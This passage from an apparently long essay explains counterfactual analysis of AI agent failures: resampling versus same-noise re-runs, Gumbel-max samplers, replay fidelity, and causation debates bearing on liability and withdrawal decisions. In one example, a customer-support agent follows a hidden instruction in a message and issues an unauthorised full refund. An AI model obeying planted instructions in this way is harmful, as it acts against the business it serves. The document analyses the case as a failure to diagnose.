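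All these limits depend on the assumption that each case can happen only once. That assumption is hard to dispute for patients and companies, but an operator can sometimes copy a program and run it again from the same state.

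## Re-running a recorded AI agent

Suppose a company's old agent left notes, and a successor read them and moved important data to a disk that later failed. An operator who saved the successor's state just before it opened the notes can restore that state, blank the notes and see what the successor does.

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent built on one can act differently each time it starts from the same state. The operator can handle this randomness in two ways, which suit different questions. In resampling, the agent continues from the restored state with new random draws. In a same-noise re-run, the operator changes one thing, here the notes, and keeps every random draw the same.

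### One pair of probabilities, two samplers

Suppose the successor moves the data with probability 0.6 after reading the notes and with probability 0.4 without them. The part of the program that turns a probability into a decision is called the sampler. It draws a number U between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here are two possible samplers:

Sampler 1: move the data if U is below the probability, which is 0.6 with the notes and 0.4 without them.

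Sampler 2: with the notes, move the data if U is below 0.6. Without the notes, move it if U is 0.6 or more.

| Draw U | Sampler 1, with notes | Sampler 1, without | Sampler 2, with notes | Sampler 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | moves | moves | moves | leaves |
| from 0.4 up to 0.6 | moves | leaves | moves | leaves |
| 0.6 or more | leaves | leaves | leaves | moves |

Both samplers move the data 60% of the time with the notes and 40% of the time without them, so nobody could tell them apart by counting decisions.

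In the recorded run, the successor read the notes and moved the data, so U was below 0.6. Under sampler 1, it would have left the data alone without the notes only if U was between 0.4 and 0.6, which is a third of the range from 0 to 0.6, so the chance is 1/3. Under sampler 2, it would have left the data alone for any U below 0.6, so the chance is 1. These are also the lower and upper bounds on the probability of necessity in the running example, where the outage rates were 60% and 40%.

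Resampling gives neither answer. If the operator blanks the notes and runs the successor 1,000 times with fresh noise, the successor will leave the data alone in about 600 runs, whichever sampler it uses. The result would be the same if the successor had left the data alone in the recorded run, because resampling uses nothing that happened after the restored state. The 0.6 is the answer to the interventional question of how often the successor would leave the data alone if someone blanked the notes in this state.

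A same-noise re-run uses the draw from the original run. If the operator recorded U as 0.25, the successor would have moved the data anyway under sampler 1 and left it alone under sampler 2. Given the sampler and the recorded draw, the single-case question about this decision has a yes-or-no answer.

Resampling can still be more informative than a randomized trial, because every continuation starts from this company's own files and settings. If the successor almost never moves the data without the notes, resampling can also nearly settle the single case, because the bounds given earlier are then narrow for any sampler.

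Sharing random draws between runs, a technique that simulation researchers call common random numbers, can also make averages more precise. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) tests this by running simulated fires from 32 saved moments, with and without an agent's attempt to suppress the fire. The variance of the estimated benefit was 934 times larger when the two runs used independent random draws for the fire's behavior than when they shared them. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies the same technique to training language-model agents.

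The benefit of sharing U depends on the sampler. In our example, the notes add 0.2 to the probability that the agent moves the data under either sampler. If the draws are independent, the difference between one run with the notes and one without has a variance of 0.48. Sharing U lowers the variance to 0.16 under sampler 1 but raises it to 0.96 under sampler 2, because sampler 2 makes the two runs respond to the same draw in opposite ways.

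### The Gumbel-max model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler picks one. Because the vocabulary is so large, there are far more ways to link the choices under two conditions than in the example above.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrated the problem with four numbered outcomes. Here are their probabilities, with disks in place of the numbers:

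| Disk | Probability with notes | Probability without notes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 25% |
| C | 30% | 25% |
| D | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the sampler lays the disks end to end along the line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the disk whose stretch contains U. The successor read the notes and picked disk B, so U was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the order is A, B, C, D, then disk C covers that range without the notes, and the successor would have picked C. If the order is A, B, D, C, it would have picked D. The order doesn't change any of the probabilities.

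Oberst and Sontag found the switch from B to C implausible because removing the notes made C less likely and left B as likely as before. They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability to rule out such switches. Under this condition, the outcome can switch to another option only if the intervention multiplied that option's probability by a larger factor than it multiplied the probability of the option that occurred. Here the factors are 0 for A, 1 for B, 0.83 for C and 2.5 for D, so the successor could have switched only to D.

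The Gumbel-max model is a sampler that satisfies this condition. It works in three steps:

1. For each option, draw a separate random number u between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u). This is called Gumbel noise.
2. Add g to the logarithm of the option's probability.
3. Pick the option with the highest total.

A known mathematical result guarantees that this procedure picks each option with the right probability. To compute a counterfactual, we keep the noise and change the probabilities. In the two-option example, suppose the noise was 0.5 for moving the data and 0.3 for leaving it:

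| | Total for moving | Total for leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With notes (0.6 and 0.4) | −0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 | −0.92 + 0.3 = −0.62 | moves |
| Without notes (0.4 and 0.6) | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 | leaves |

With this noise, whether the successor moved the data depended on the notes. If the noise for moving the data had been 1.0, the successor would have moved it with or without them.

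When nobody recorded the noise, we can average over the noise values that would have produced the observed choice. For two options, Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity, so the chance that the notes made the difference is 1/3, as under sampler 1. For the four disks, the Gumbel-max model gives a 77% chance that, without the notes, the successor would have picked B again and a 23% chance that it would have picked D. Resampling without the notes would give B 25% of the time, C 25% and D 50%.

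Oberst and Sontag designed the Gumbel-max model to help doctors check treatment rules that a computer had learned from records, not for use with language models. In a test with 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, standard methods rated a learned rule better than the treatment the patients had received, although it was worse. The researchers used the Gumbel-max model to find the patients, 10% of the total, who had died but would probably have lived under the new rule, according to the learned model of the disease. One of these patients' records showed that the rule would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The learned model did not include blood sugar, and keeping the noise fixed doesn't correct a wrong model of the environment, so the counterfactual for this patient was too optimistic.

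### Applying the model to text

Two groups applied the Gumbel-max model to language models in 2024. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built it into the sampler and saved the state of the random number generator at every token. In their example, the model generates text that names blue as its favourite colour and describes it as the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and reuse the same noise, the new text describes purple as the colour of lavender. With fresh noise, the model might continue with an unrelated sentence.

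Restarting the program with the same random seed would not be enough. The model would resume from the middle of its answer but use the random draws from the beginning, so each token would get the wrong noise.

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead start from finished text and infer noise that could have produced it. They use this to see how edits to a model's internals would have changed particular sentences, and find that edits aimed at one feature, such as gender, also change unrelated parts of the text. They acknowledge that other samplers would give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. They justify Gumbel noise mainly by its simplicity and by precedent, since it fits a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

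This kind of sampler favours the token that originally occurred, whatever it means in the new context. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, criticize this with an example from a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is now to face the animal. The token-level method makes "2" more likely in the new scene, even though that would be a reckless choice for an agent that had chosen cautiously before. The same thing could happen to our successor if blanking the notes changed the order in which it listed the disks.

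Pona and colleagues instead label each action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and infer the noise at that level. Across three datasets, their counterfactuals preserved the meaning of the original action better than token-level ones did. But they designed the method to preserve meaning, so this result doesn't show that the agent would have acted that way. The user also has to choose the labels, and different labels can lead to different answers. For example, an agent that hid from the bear might have been cautious or following a rule about bears.

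### Should the answer depend on the sampler?

Most computers generate random numbers with a fixed procedure, so the program that ran used one particular sampler and one particular sequence of draws. On this view, the answer to the single-case question is what that code would have produced without the notes. If the program used sampler 2, a calculation with the Gumbel-max model describes a different program.

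Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that such an answer depends on irrelevant details. Suppose a program takes its random seed from the clock. Adding "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday" to the question "What would it have written if the prompt had been different?" could then change the answer. Beckers argues that people who build and use a language model intend its probabilities to be real chances and don't care how the code imitates them. To find out what the model might have written in response to another prompt, we should therefore run it on that prompt. For the successor, this gives 0.6.

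The disagreement can be large even in simple cases. Beckers imagines a model that is equally likely to give any of 1,000 outputs under either of two prompts. Counterfactual stability implies that the model would certainly have given the same output under the other prompt. Beckers puts the chance at one in 1,000.

Beckers accepts that a preference for similar outputs can be useful for some purposes but treats it as an addition to the basic answer. That preference also doesn't single out the Gumbel-max model, because other researchers have shown that many samplers satisfy counterfactual stability but give different counterfactuals.

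There is another reason to doubt that the sampler's code should determine who is to blame. If a supplier replaced sampler 2 with sampler 1 in an update, the share of data moves that depended on the notes would fall from 100% to 33%, yet no customer could detect the change from the agent's decisions. However, an engineer who wants to reproduce a particular crash does need the draws that led to it, because resampling might produce the crash only once in 10,000 runs.

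The two sides therefore disagree about what the question means, and more experiments would not resolve this. We need a same-noise re-run if we treat the random draws as circumstances that stay fixed, but resampling is enough if we treat them as chance that could have gone differently.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Most systems that re-run agents use resampling. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that looks for the step at which a run went wrong. In one example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, decides to obey, and then issues the refund. The refund is the harmful act, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

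To measure how much a step mattered, the tool keeps the earlier steps fixed and repeatedly has the agent choose again at that step and continue the run. Because the agent also chooses again at every later step, an early step that had nothing to do with the failure can appear important. The tool therefore selects the last step at which choosing again still changes how often the run fails.

A single-step test can't divide responsibility between steps that cause a failure only in combination. For these cases the tool uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Shah tested it on an artificial run in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, as they had. The published figures imply that each step would go wrong 30% of the time if redrawn. We can then work out how often the run ends badly:

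| Steps kept as they were | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| One of the two | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Keeping one step adds 21 percentage points if we keep it first, and 70 points if we have already kept the other. The average is 45.5 points, or 0.455, and by symmetry the other step has the same average. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step.

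The failure needed both errors, so this run would not have failed if either step had gone right. Each error's probability of necessity is therefore 100%. The credits measure something different, because the Shapley value divides the 91-point difference between 9% and 100% among the steps. Shah's published tests with known answers use only artificial models like this one, so they show that the arithmetic works but not how accurate the tool is on real agents.

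### Testing repairs against a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses re-runs to score other models' explanations of an agent's failures. The agent does office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and adjusting stock. When it fails, another model reads the full record and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the state before that step, carry out the replacement and let the original agent continue from there five times.

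They also run a placebo. They restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and let the agent continue five times with fresh noise. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo. The placebo is needed because agents often recover without help. When the researchers repeated the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

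Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models tested on 62 recorded failures, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

In one 44-step run, the agent failed because it sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five after the placebo. Another model proposed changing a refund at step 42, which made the outcome worse. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the placebo.

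Canale and Soulis's score, which they call "an interventional quantity", measures how much a repair changes the chance of success from a given state. If a repair made success certain, we could also conclude that the recorded run would have succeeded with it. Five successes out of five don't establish certainty, because they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. Several hundred successes without a failure would be much stronger evidence.

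A successful repair also doesn't show where the failure began. Suppose an agent doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the refund amount could each lead to success, and both repairs would earn full credit.

To select failures that recur, the researchers kept a run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most 20% of placebo continuations from an early checkpoint. This makes the scores more reliable, but it leaves out failures due mostly to bad luck, where resampling and same-noise re-runs are most likely to give different answers.

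### Checking that the restored state is the right one

Any re-run depends on restoring everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that a saved state can look complete when it isn't. They ran a fixed script instead of a language model in a test environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one and compared the continuation with the original run.

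With a tool failure rate of 5%, the restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states. At a rate of 20%, it differed in 20 of the 24. Yet five restored copies of the same state always matched one another. The saved files omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all the copies resumed from the same wrong place. When the researchers saved and restored that position as well, every continuation matched the original.

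Comparing copies with one another is therefore a poor test of a re-run. The operator should first repeat the recorded episode without changing anything and check that the new run matches the record. Comparing only final results is also not enough. In this experiment, every run received the same final grade because the script retried each failed tool until it worked.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the code that an agent had written in 2024 during 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of phone apps. With the recorded settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the difference between the two settings came from printed text about when login tokens expire. When they compared only databases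 and test results, the difference shrank from 26 runs to four.

Two copies can match perfectly up to a certain point and still differ afterwards. In one case, the two reconstruction methods produced copies that passed every check and had identical database contents. When the researchers requested a password reset in both, the copies printed the same response but stored different reset codes, because their random number generators were in different states. In another test, the researchers logged out and tried to use an earlier login token. One copy accepted the token and created a music playlist, while the other refused it.

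Hidden differences like these are a smaller problem for resampling, which replaces the random draws anyway. But a missing login token or file can change how often an outcome occurs, and more runs would not reveal the error. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), whose method re-runs software agents during training, likewise reports that averaging reduces random errors from imperfect replay but generally can't remove a systematic shift.

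### Models that run on someone else's computers

Many companies use language models through an outside provider, which makes same-noise re-runs difficult. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many customers' requests together, and Shah explains that the batch size can affect these calculations. A tiny difference can change one token, and all the later text may then differ. This can happen even when the model is set to always pick the most likely token.

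Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four repeated calls reproduced the original answer. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls did. The hosted test was small, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Still, an operator can't assume that a hosted model will repeat its answers, and after an incident it's too late to record the random draws. The operator can still resample if the provider hasn't replaced the model.

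### Matching the draws after the runs diverge

A same-noise re-run also needs a rule for matching random draws between the two runs. Suppose a tool fails at random, and the original agent's fifth request went to a backup server and failed. Without the notes, the agent makes an extra request early on, so its request to the backup server is now its sixth. If the rule matches draws by position in the sequence, that request gets a different draw and may succeed, but if it matches them by server and time, the request may fail again.

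The program's code determines which of its own random draws would have happened anyway, but the person doing the re-run has to decide this for events in the outside world. A power cut at noon probably would have happened anyway, but whether a server would have been overloaded at noon may depend on what the agent had sent it that morning. Shah leaves same-noise comparisons to future work, partly because draws are hard to match once two runs have different histories.

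### Actions that reach the outside world

Re-running an agent that sends emails, makes payments or deletes files would repeat those actions, so the operator has to connect the copy to simulated tools. Shah's tool works only with simulated tools. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) also lists irreversible operations and changing outside services among the limits on replay.

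The record can supply the simulated tools' responses only while the agent makes the same requests. If the agent without the notes looks up a customer that the original agent never looked up, the operator needs another source for the answer. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes one approach for agents that control equipment. The researchers re-run the language model with its actual sampler and use a simulator, such as a detailed digital copy of the physical system, to estimate how the equipment would have responded. Only the language model's part of the calculation uses the real mechanism, so the rest is only as reliable as the simulator.

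Changing what an agent reads also leaves the world around it unchanged. Suppose the old agent wrote misleading notes and damaged a disk. Blanking the notes on the day of withdrawal shows what difference the notes made, given the damaged disk. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the whole effect of an earlier event requires starting from before it happened. They cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents try to fix several bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers first reset the program to a correct state, but only 36.5% when the agents started from what earlier work had left behind. Editing the agents' notes would not have revealed this difference, since it came from the code.

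To measure all of an agent's retained influence by re-running, the operator would need a copy of the company's systems from before the deployment and would have to run it forward through the months the agent was active.

### People and institutions

An operator cannot return the people who worked at the company during those months to their earlier state. Their actions may be in the logs, but many of those actions were responses to the agent. Suppose an engineer restarted a server because the agent had sent a warning. Without the agent there would have been no warning, so a re-run that removes the agent but repeats the restart mixes the history with the agent and the history without it. Leaving the restart out could also be wrong, because the engineer might have noticed the problem without the agent.

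The operator could use language models to play the staff, as He and colleagues did for the members of an online discussion, but the answer would then be about simulated staff. The same problem arises with customers, suppliers and regulators, and it gets worse as the re-run gets longer, because each changed decision affects what other people do next.

A re-run is therefore most reliable for short stretches in which software acts alone. An engineer with the right state, the original sampler and the recorded draws could establish that the successor would have left the data where it was that night if the notes had been blank. The re-run would not show whether a staff member would have moved the data to the same disk the following week.

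## Whether the single-case question has an answer and who needs one

An engineer who asks whether one company's outage would have happened without its agent assumes that the question has an answer. If no re-run can provide one, researchers disagree about whether the answer exists but is unknown, or doesn't exist at all.

### Fixed mechanisms and untestable claims

Pearl holds that a company's circumstances fix what would have happened to it. In *Comment* (2000), he admits that this sounds fatalistic if we think of a unit as a named person doomed to respond in a certain way. He finds it more natural if we think of the unit as everything that might affect the response, including events after the treatment. In his view, these details together determine the outcome, and what we call randomness is our ignorance of them. He compares claims about what would have happened to predictions from Ohm's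 law. If 10 volts drive a current of 2 amps through a resistor, an engineer can say that 3 amps would have needed 15 volts, although nobody can pass both currents through it at once.

Pearl was replying to the statistician Philip Dawid. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), Dawid objects that our conclusions may depend on assumptions about outcomes under a treatment that a unit didn't receive, and that nobody can check those assumptions. He also proposes that models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can tell them apart. Populations A and B, described earlier, produce the same trial results but have probabilities of necessity of 1/3 and 1. By Dawid's principle, the trial gives us no reason to assert either number.

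Dawid considers the single-case question both important and untestable. Dawid's example is "My headache has gone. Was it the aspirin?", as distinct from "I have a headache. Will aspirin help?" Pearl calls this position inconsistent, because an answer that matters will affect later decisions, whose results we can observe. Researchers could give people aspirin for one headache after another and check whether those who recovered the first time benefit more than average the next time.

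*The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates what such a test could find with a trial in which 30 out of 100 people recover with aspirin and 12 out of 100 recover without it. If recovery depended only on lasting traits, everyone who recovered with aspirin once would do so again. If recovery were a matter of chance each time, only 30% of them would.

Repeated trials can therefore measure how stable people's responses are, but their results apply to the next headache. Applying them to the last one requires assuming that the person and the circumstances haven't changed. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, doubt that individual effects are usually stable enough, or easy enough to estimate. They cite a study in which volunteers repeatedly took two formulations of a drug. The average over all volunteers was a better guide to how the formulations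 compared in one person than that person's own results.

Pearl also argues that science benefits from theories about things nobody can observe yet. Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks did, but the Greeks' speculation about the shape of the world led Eratosthenes to measure the earth's radius. This is a good reason to let researchers use counterfactual models, but a weaker reason to believe what a particular model implies about one company, since many Greek speculations were wrong.

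### Chance in the mechanism

A third possibility is that the mechanism itself involves chance, so there is only a probability to know. Beckers (2025) defends this view in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* as a compromise between Pearl and Dawid.

Pearl can turn any model that contains chance into one that doesn't by adding a hidden variable that lists each unit's outcome under every treatment. Beckers asks whether this variable describes anything real. If it is only a label for the unit, it adds nothing to our knowledge of the world. If it stands for real traits, then measuring them would let us predict every outcome perfectly, and we have little evidence that outcomes are generally that predictable.

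Beckers also argues that such traits don't always exist, even in a world without chance. Suppose the most detailed description of a die throw is the face it shows, and our model records only whether that face was a six. If it wasn't, any of the other five faces is possible. To remove this uncertainty, we could add a second variable that identifies the face, which would need at least five values. But Beckers requires that every value of one variable can occur with every value of the other, so there would have to be at least five different ways to throw a six. This contradicts the assumption that the face is the most detailed description.

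The obvious objection is that we should have recorded the face. Beckers replies that nobody has a way to choose the right variables without presupposing the answer. Many useful concepts, such as inflation or civil war, also have no agreed translation into finer physical facts. The argument shows that a coarse description can allow for chance even when all the finer facts are fixed, but not that server outages are a matter of chance.

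In Beckers's account, an event keeps its actual outcome if the imagined change doesn't affect any of its causes. Otherwise, its outcome is left to chance again. Beckers discusses a Russian roulette example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a person spins and fires a gun that holds one bullet and has either six or seven chambers. If someone picks the six-chamber gun and dies, the chance that they would have survived with the other gun is 6/7 on Beckers's account. If hidden details of the person's situation fixed both outcomes, and we knew only the two death rates, that probability could be anything from 1/7 to 1.

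The account gives exact probabilities only if the model includes every cause. Beckers accepts this limit and suggests that the account suits systems people have built, including computer programs and AI systems. Companies differ in ways that nobody has fully recorded, so the account can't give exact probabilities for them, even if chance is real.

### Closest possible worlds

The philosopher David Lewis gave an account of counterfactuals that fits everyday speech and doesn't require a causal model or equations. It says that "without the agent, there would have been no outage" is true if there is no outage in the possible worlds that lack the agent but otherwise resemble ours most closely. Lewis allowed these worlds a "small miracle", a minor break in the laws of nature just before the change, so that the whole past wouldn't have to be different.

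Its weakness, as Watson and Beckers point out, is that it depends heavily on what counts as similar. Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, try to remove the vagueness by computing similarity from a list of facts and a list of causal rules. In their example, pressing a key makes a video game character jump, and nobody has pressed it. Their definition implies only that the character might have jumped if the player had pressed the key, because a world in which the rule fails can count as just as close as one in which it holds. We can conclude that the character would have jumped only if we explicitly specify that the rule stays in place. An engineer using Lewis's account therefore still has to decide which facts and rules to hold fixed.

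### The coin-flip bet

These accounts often agree, as they do on the bet described at the start, which Wang and colleagues credit to a 2017 textbook by Jonas Peters and co-authors. Neither guess is better on average, but a friend who said heads and lost would have won $10,000 by saying tails. Pearl's account gives this answer because the noise behind the toss stays the same, Beckers's because the guess isn't one of the causes of the toss, and Lewis's because the toss lands the same way in the closest world with a different guess.

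Suppose instead that the friend tosses the coin after guessing, using the right hand after guessing heads and the left hand after guessing tails, so a different guess would have led to a different toss. On Beckers's account, the friend would then have had a 50% chance of winning with the other guess. On Pearl's, there is a fact about how the left-handed toss would have landed, but nobody knows it. An AI agent's influence usually resembles this second version of the bet, because the agent changes the servers and settings that produce the outage.

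Knowing that tails would have won doesn't help the friend with the next bet. But it could matter a great deal if an adviser had recommended heads and the friend now wanted the adviser to pay the $10,000.

### Which decisions need which answer

| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to adopt a withdrawal procedure | Outage rates with agents withdrawn and with agents kept | Interventional |
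| Which procedure to use | Outage rates under each procedure | Interventional |
| Whether to certify a class of systems as cleanly removable | Outage rates after withdrawal and without deployment | Interventional, unless the certificate covers every deployment |
| What to change after an incident | How often each repair would prevent another one | Interventional |
| Whether the supplier is liable for an outage | Whether this outage would have happened without the agent | Single-case |

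For the first two decisions, Dawid's approach is enough. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) describes someone with a headache who compares how long it might last with and without aspirin, and takes the aspirin if that prospect is better. An operator can compare withdrawal procedures the same way, without a group of companies that never deployed the agent. If 52% of companies have an outage after one procedure and 68% after another, the first procedure is better, whatever the outage rate would have been without any agent.

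Certification does need a never-deployed group. A certificate of "no effect on the outage rate" doesn't establish "no deployment made worse", because the average effect can be zero when outages caused cancel outages prevented. The second claim depends on the joint distribution of outcomes with and without the leftovers. But a trial can still support a useful promise when outages are rare. If 2% of companies in each group have an outage, the leftovers caused outages at no more than 2% of companies, whereas with rates of 50% they could have caused outages at half of them. About 1,500 companies per group would be enough to estimate the difference between two rates of 2% to within 1 percentage point.

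After an outage, an engineer has to decide what to repair, and the outage itself is evidence about the company. Pearl argues that most practical decisions are like this, because people usually act to change something they have observed, so he considers counterfactual questions the norm. The engineer could avoid these questions by running a trial among companies that have just had a similar outage, with half of them deleting the old agent's scripts. Pearl objects that we would need such data for every combination of observations, and we rarely have it. A causal model can help make up for the missing data, but the engineer is still trying to predict future outages.

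Liability is different because courts often use a "but-for" test to decide whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's action. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the example of Anders, who developed an inflammation of the heart after a vaccination. No court can observe whether he would have stayed healthy without the vaccine, so it has to work with a probability. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) treats this as the personal probability of whoever must answer the question, much as a judge or jury has to weigh an expert witness's statistics.

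Statistics are sometimes enough to decide a single case. In the aspirin trial, the probability that a recovery depended on the aspirin is at least 1 − 12/30, or 60%, which meets a standard of "more probable than not". In the running example, however, the trial alone places the corresponding probability anywhere from 33% to 100%. A court that treated outages as pure chance, with no hidden differences between companies, would get 60% and find against the supplier. A court that assumed the agent's leftovers never prevent outages would get 33% and find for the supplier.

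More data can make this dispute irrelevant. If the company chose its agent, the earlier range of 22% to 33% applies, and the supplier would win whether or not outages involve chance.

A legislature could also replace the but-for test with a rule that needs only averages. Because withdrawn agents are followed by 60 outages per 100 companies instead of 40, the rule could make suppliers pay a third of every loss. In population A, total payments would equal the damage the agents caused. In population B, the agents caused all 60 outages and prevented 40 others, so each affected company would receive only a third of its loss even though the agent caused all of it. Whether this is fair depends on whether a supplier should get credit for outages its agent prevented at other companies.

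Policy therefore sometimes needs more than averages. Wu and Wang observe that quantities that depend on the joint distribution need not improve a decision if we can state the question in terms of separate distributions. We can do this when choosing a withdrawal procedure, but not when promising that no deployment will be made worse or when applying a but-for test.

### Whether decisions should count individual harm

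Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, go further and argue that averages can be inadequate even for choosing a treatment. They compare a drug that has no effect on anyone's survival with one that saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%. If both drugs also relieve pain, they expect people with mild pain to accept the first and refuse the second. But a patient who can't tell which group they belong to has the same chance of dying with either drug. Accepting the first drug but refusing the second makes sense only for someone who considers it worse to die from a drug than from a disease.

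Their main example combines a trial with records of what patients chose for themselves. In the trial, 49% of both men and women recover with a drug and 21% recover without it. In the records, 70% of each sex take the drug, but the results differ:

| Patient's own choice and outcome | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and recovered | 19% | 49% |
| Took the drug and died | 51% | 21% |
| Avoided the drug and recovered | 21% | 21% |
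| Avoided the drug and died | 9% | 9% |

The trial shows that 21% of men would recover if nobody took the drug. The men who avoided it and recovered make up 21% of all men, so none of the men who took it would have recovered without it. The trial also shows that 49% of men would recover if everyone took the drug. The men who took it and recovered make up 49% of all men, so none of the men who avoided it would have recovered with it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The same reasoning shows that it saves 28% of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a serious risk to consider. If doctors could identify the men whom the drug would kill, 70% of men could recover.

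Dawid and Senn reply that a man about whom doctors know nothing else should take the drug, because his chance of recovery is 49% with it and 21% without it. If doctors gave the drug only to groups in which it saves more than three times as many people as it kills, they would withhold it from men, because it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The recovery rate among men would then fall from 49% to 21%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to call such a rule ethical.

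They also point out that doctors in this example can ask each man whether he wants the drug. Men who want it can recover only with it, and men who don't want it can recover only without it. Following their wishes gives the 70% recovery rate, and doctors don't need to know how many men the drug would kill. Mueller and Pearl's calculation is still useful because it shows, as the trial alone did not, that some trait separates the men the drug saves from those it kills. Once doctors know what that trait is, they can use it like any other and compare average outcomes.

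Dawid and Senn also doubt that a trial and records would ever cover similar enough people for this calculation. They cite an arthritis trial with two parts that followed nearly identical plans. Even patients on the same drug had different outcomes depending on which part they were in.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "harm". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a doctor gives a treatment with worse expected results than the alternative for patients with the same relevant features. They argue that medical ethics is often closer to the second meaning. If two treatments work equally well on average, a doctor who gives either one has met the usual standard of care, even though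 some patients would have done better with the other. The adviser in the coin-flip bet likewise caused a counterfactual harm of $10,000 without giving bad advice.

In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, a reply to Mueller and Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) report that the two kinds of analysis always agree on whether there is harm, so people on both sides would make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. If a death caused by the treatment counts exactly as much as a death prevented, the net benefit is the number of people saved minus the number killed, which a trial can measure. The two approaches can recommend different things when someone gives extra weight to deaths the treatment causes.

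Such a preference isn't irrational. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that decisions based on it can satisfy a consistent set of axioms. Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided"; the paper argues in response that statisticians shouldn't tell decision-makers what to value. But as Dawid and Senn point out, someone who gives extra weight to deaths caused by treatment must sometimes accept more deaths overall, and this remains true even if their decisions are consistent.

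### A withdrawal procedure that makes some deployments worse

In the running example, 70% of companies have an outage if they keep their agents and 60% if they withdraw them. Let h be the share of companies where withdrawal causes an outage that keeping the agent would have avoided. The share where withdrawal prevents an outage is then h + 0.1. The two rates are consistent with any h from 0 to 0.3.

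Dawid and Senn's rule is to withdraw the agents, because this leads to 10 fewer outages per 100 companies. But an operator who considers an outage caused by withdrawal twice as bad as one that withdrawal could have prevented should withdraw them only if h + 0.1 > 2h, that is, if h < 0.1. The operator can't determine this from the trial, and keeping the agents to be safe would lead to 10 more outages per 100 companies.

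The extra weight is also harder to justify here than in medicine. Sarvet and Stensrud note that rules of this kind treat giving the treatment as an act and withholding it as letting things happen. With an AI agent, it is unclear which option is the act, because an operator does something both by withdrawing an agent and by running it every day. If we regard keeping the agent as the act and double the weight of the outages it causes, the same operator should withdraw the agents whatever h is.

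Information about individual companies can settle whether to withdraw an agent without a decision about weights. In the earlier example, operators stated their choice before a coin toss. Where they would have kept the agent, withdrawal made outages more common, so both rules recommend keeping it. Where they would have withdrawn it, withdrawal lowered the outage rate from 85% to 55%. Only 15% of these companies would have had no outage with the agent running, so withdrawal caused outages at 15% of them at most. If it did cause outages at 15%, it prevented them at 45%. An operator who counts outages caused by withdrawal as twice as bad should therefore withdraw the agents at these companies, as Dawid and Senn would. An operator who counts them as five times as bad would first need evidence that withdrawal causes outages at fewer than 7.5% of these companies.
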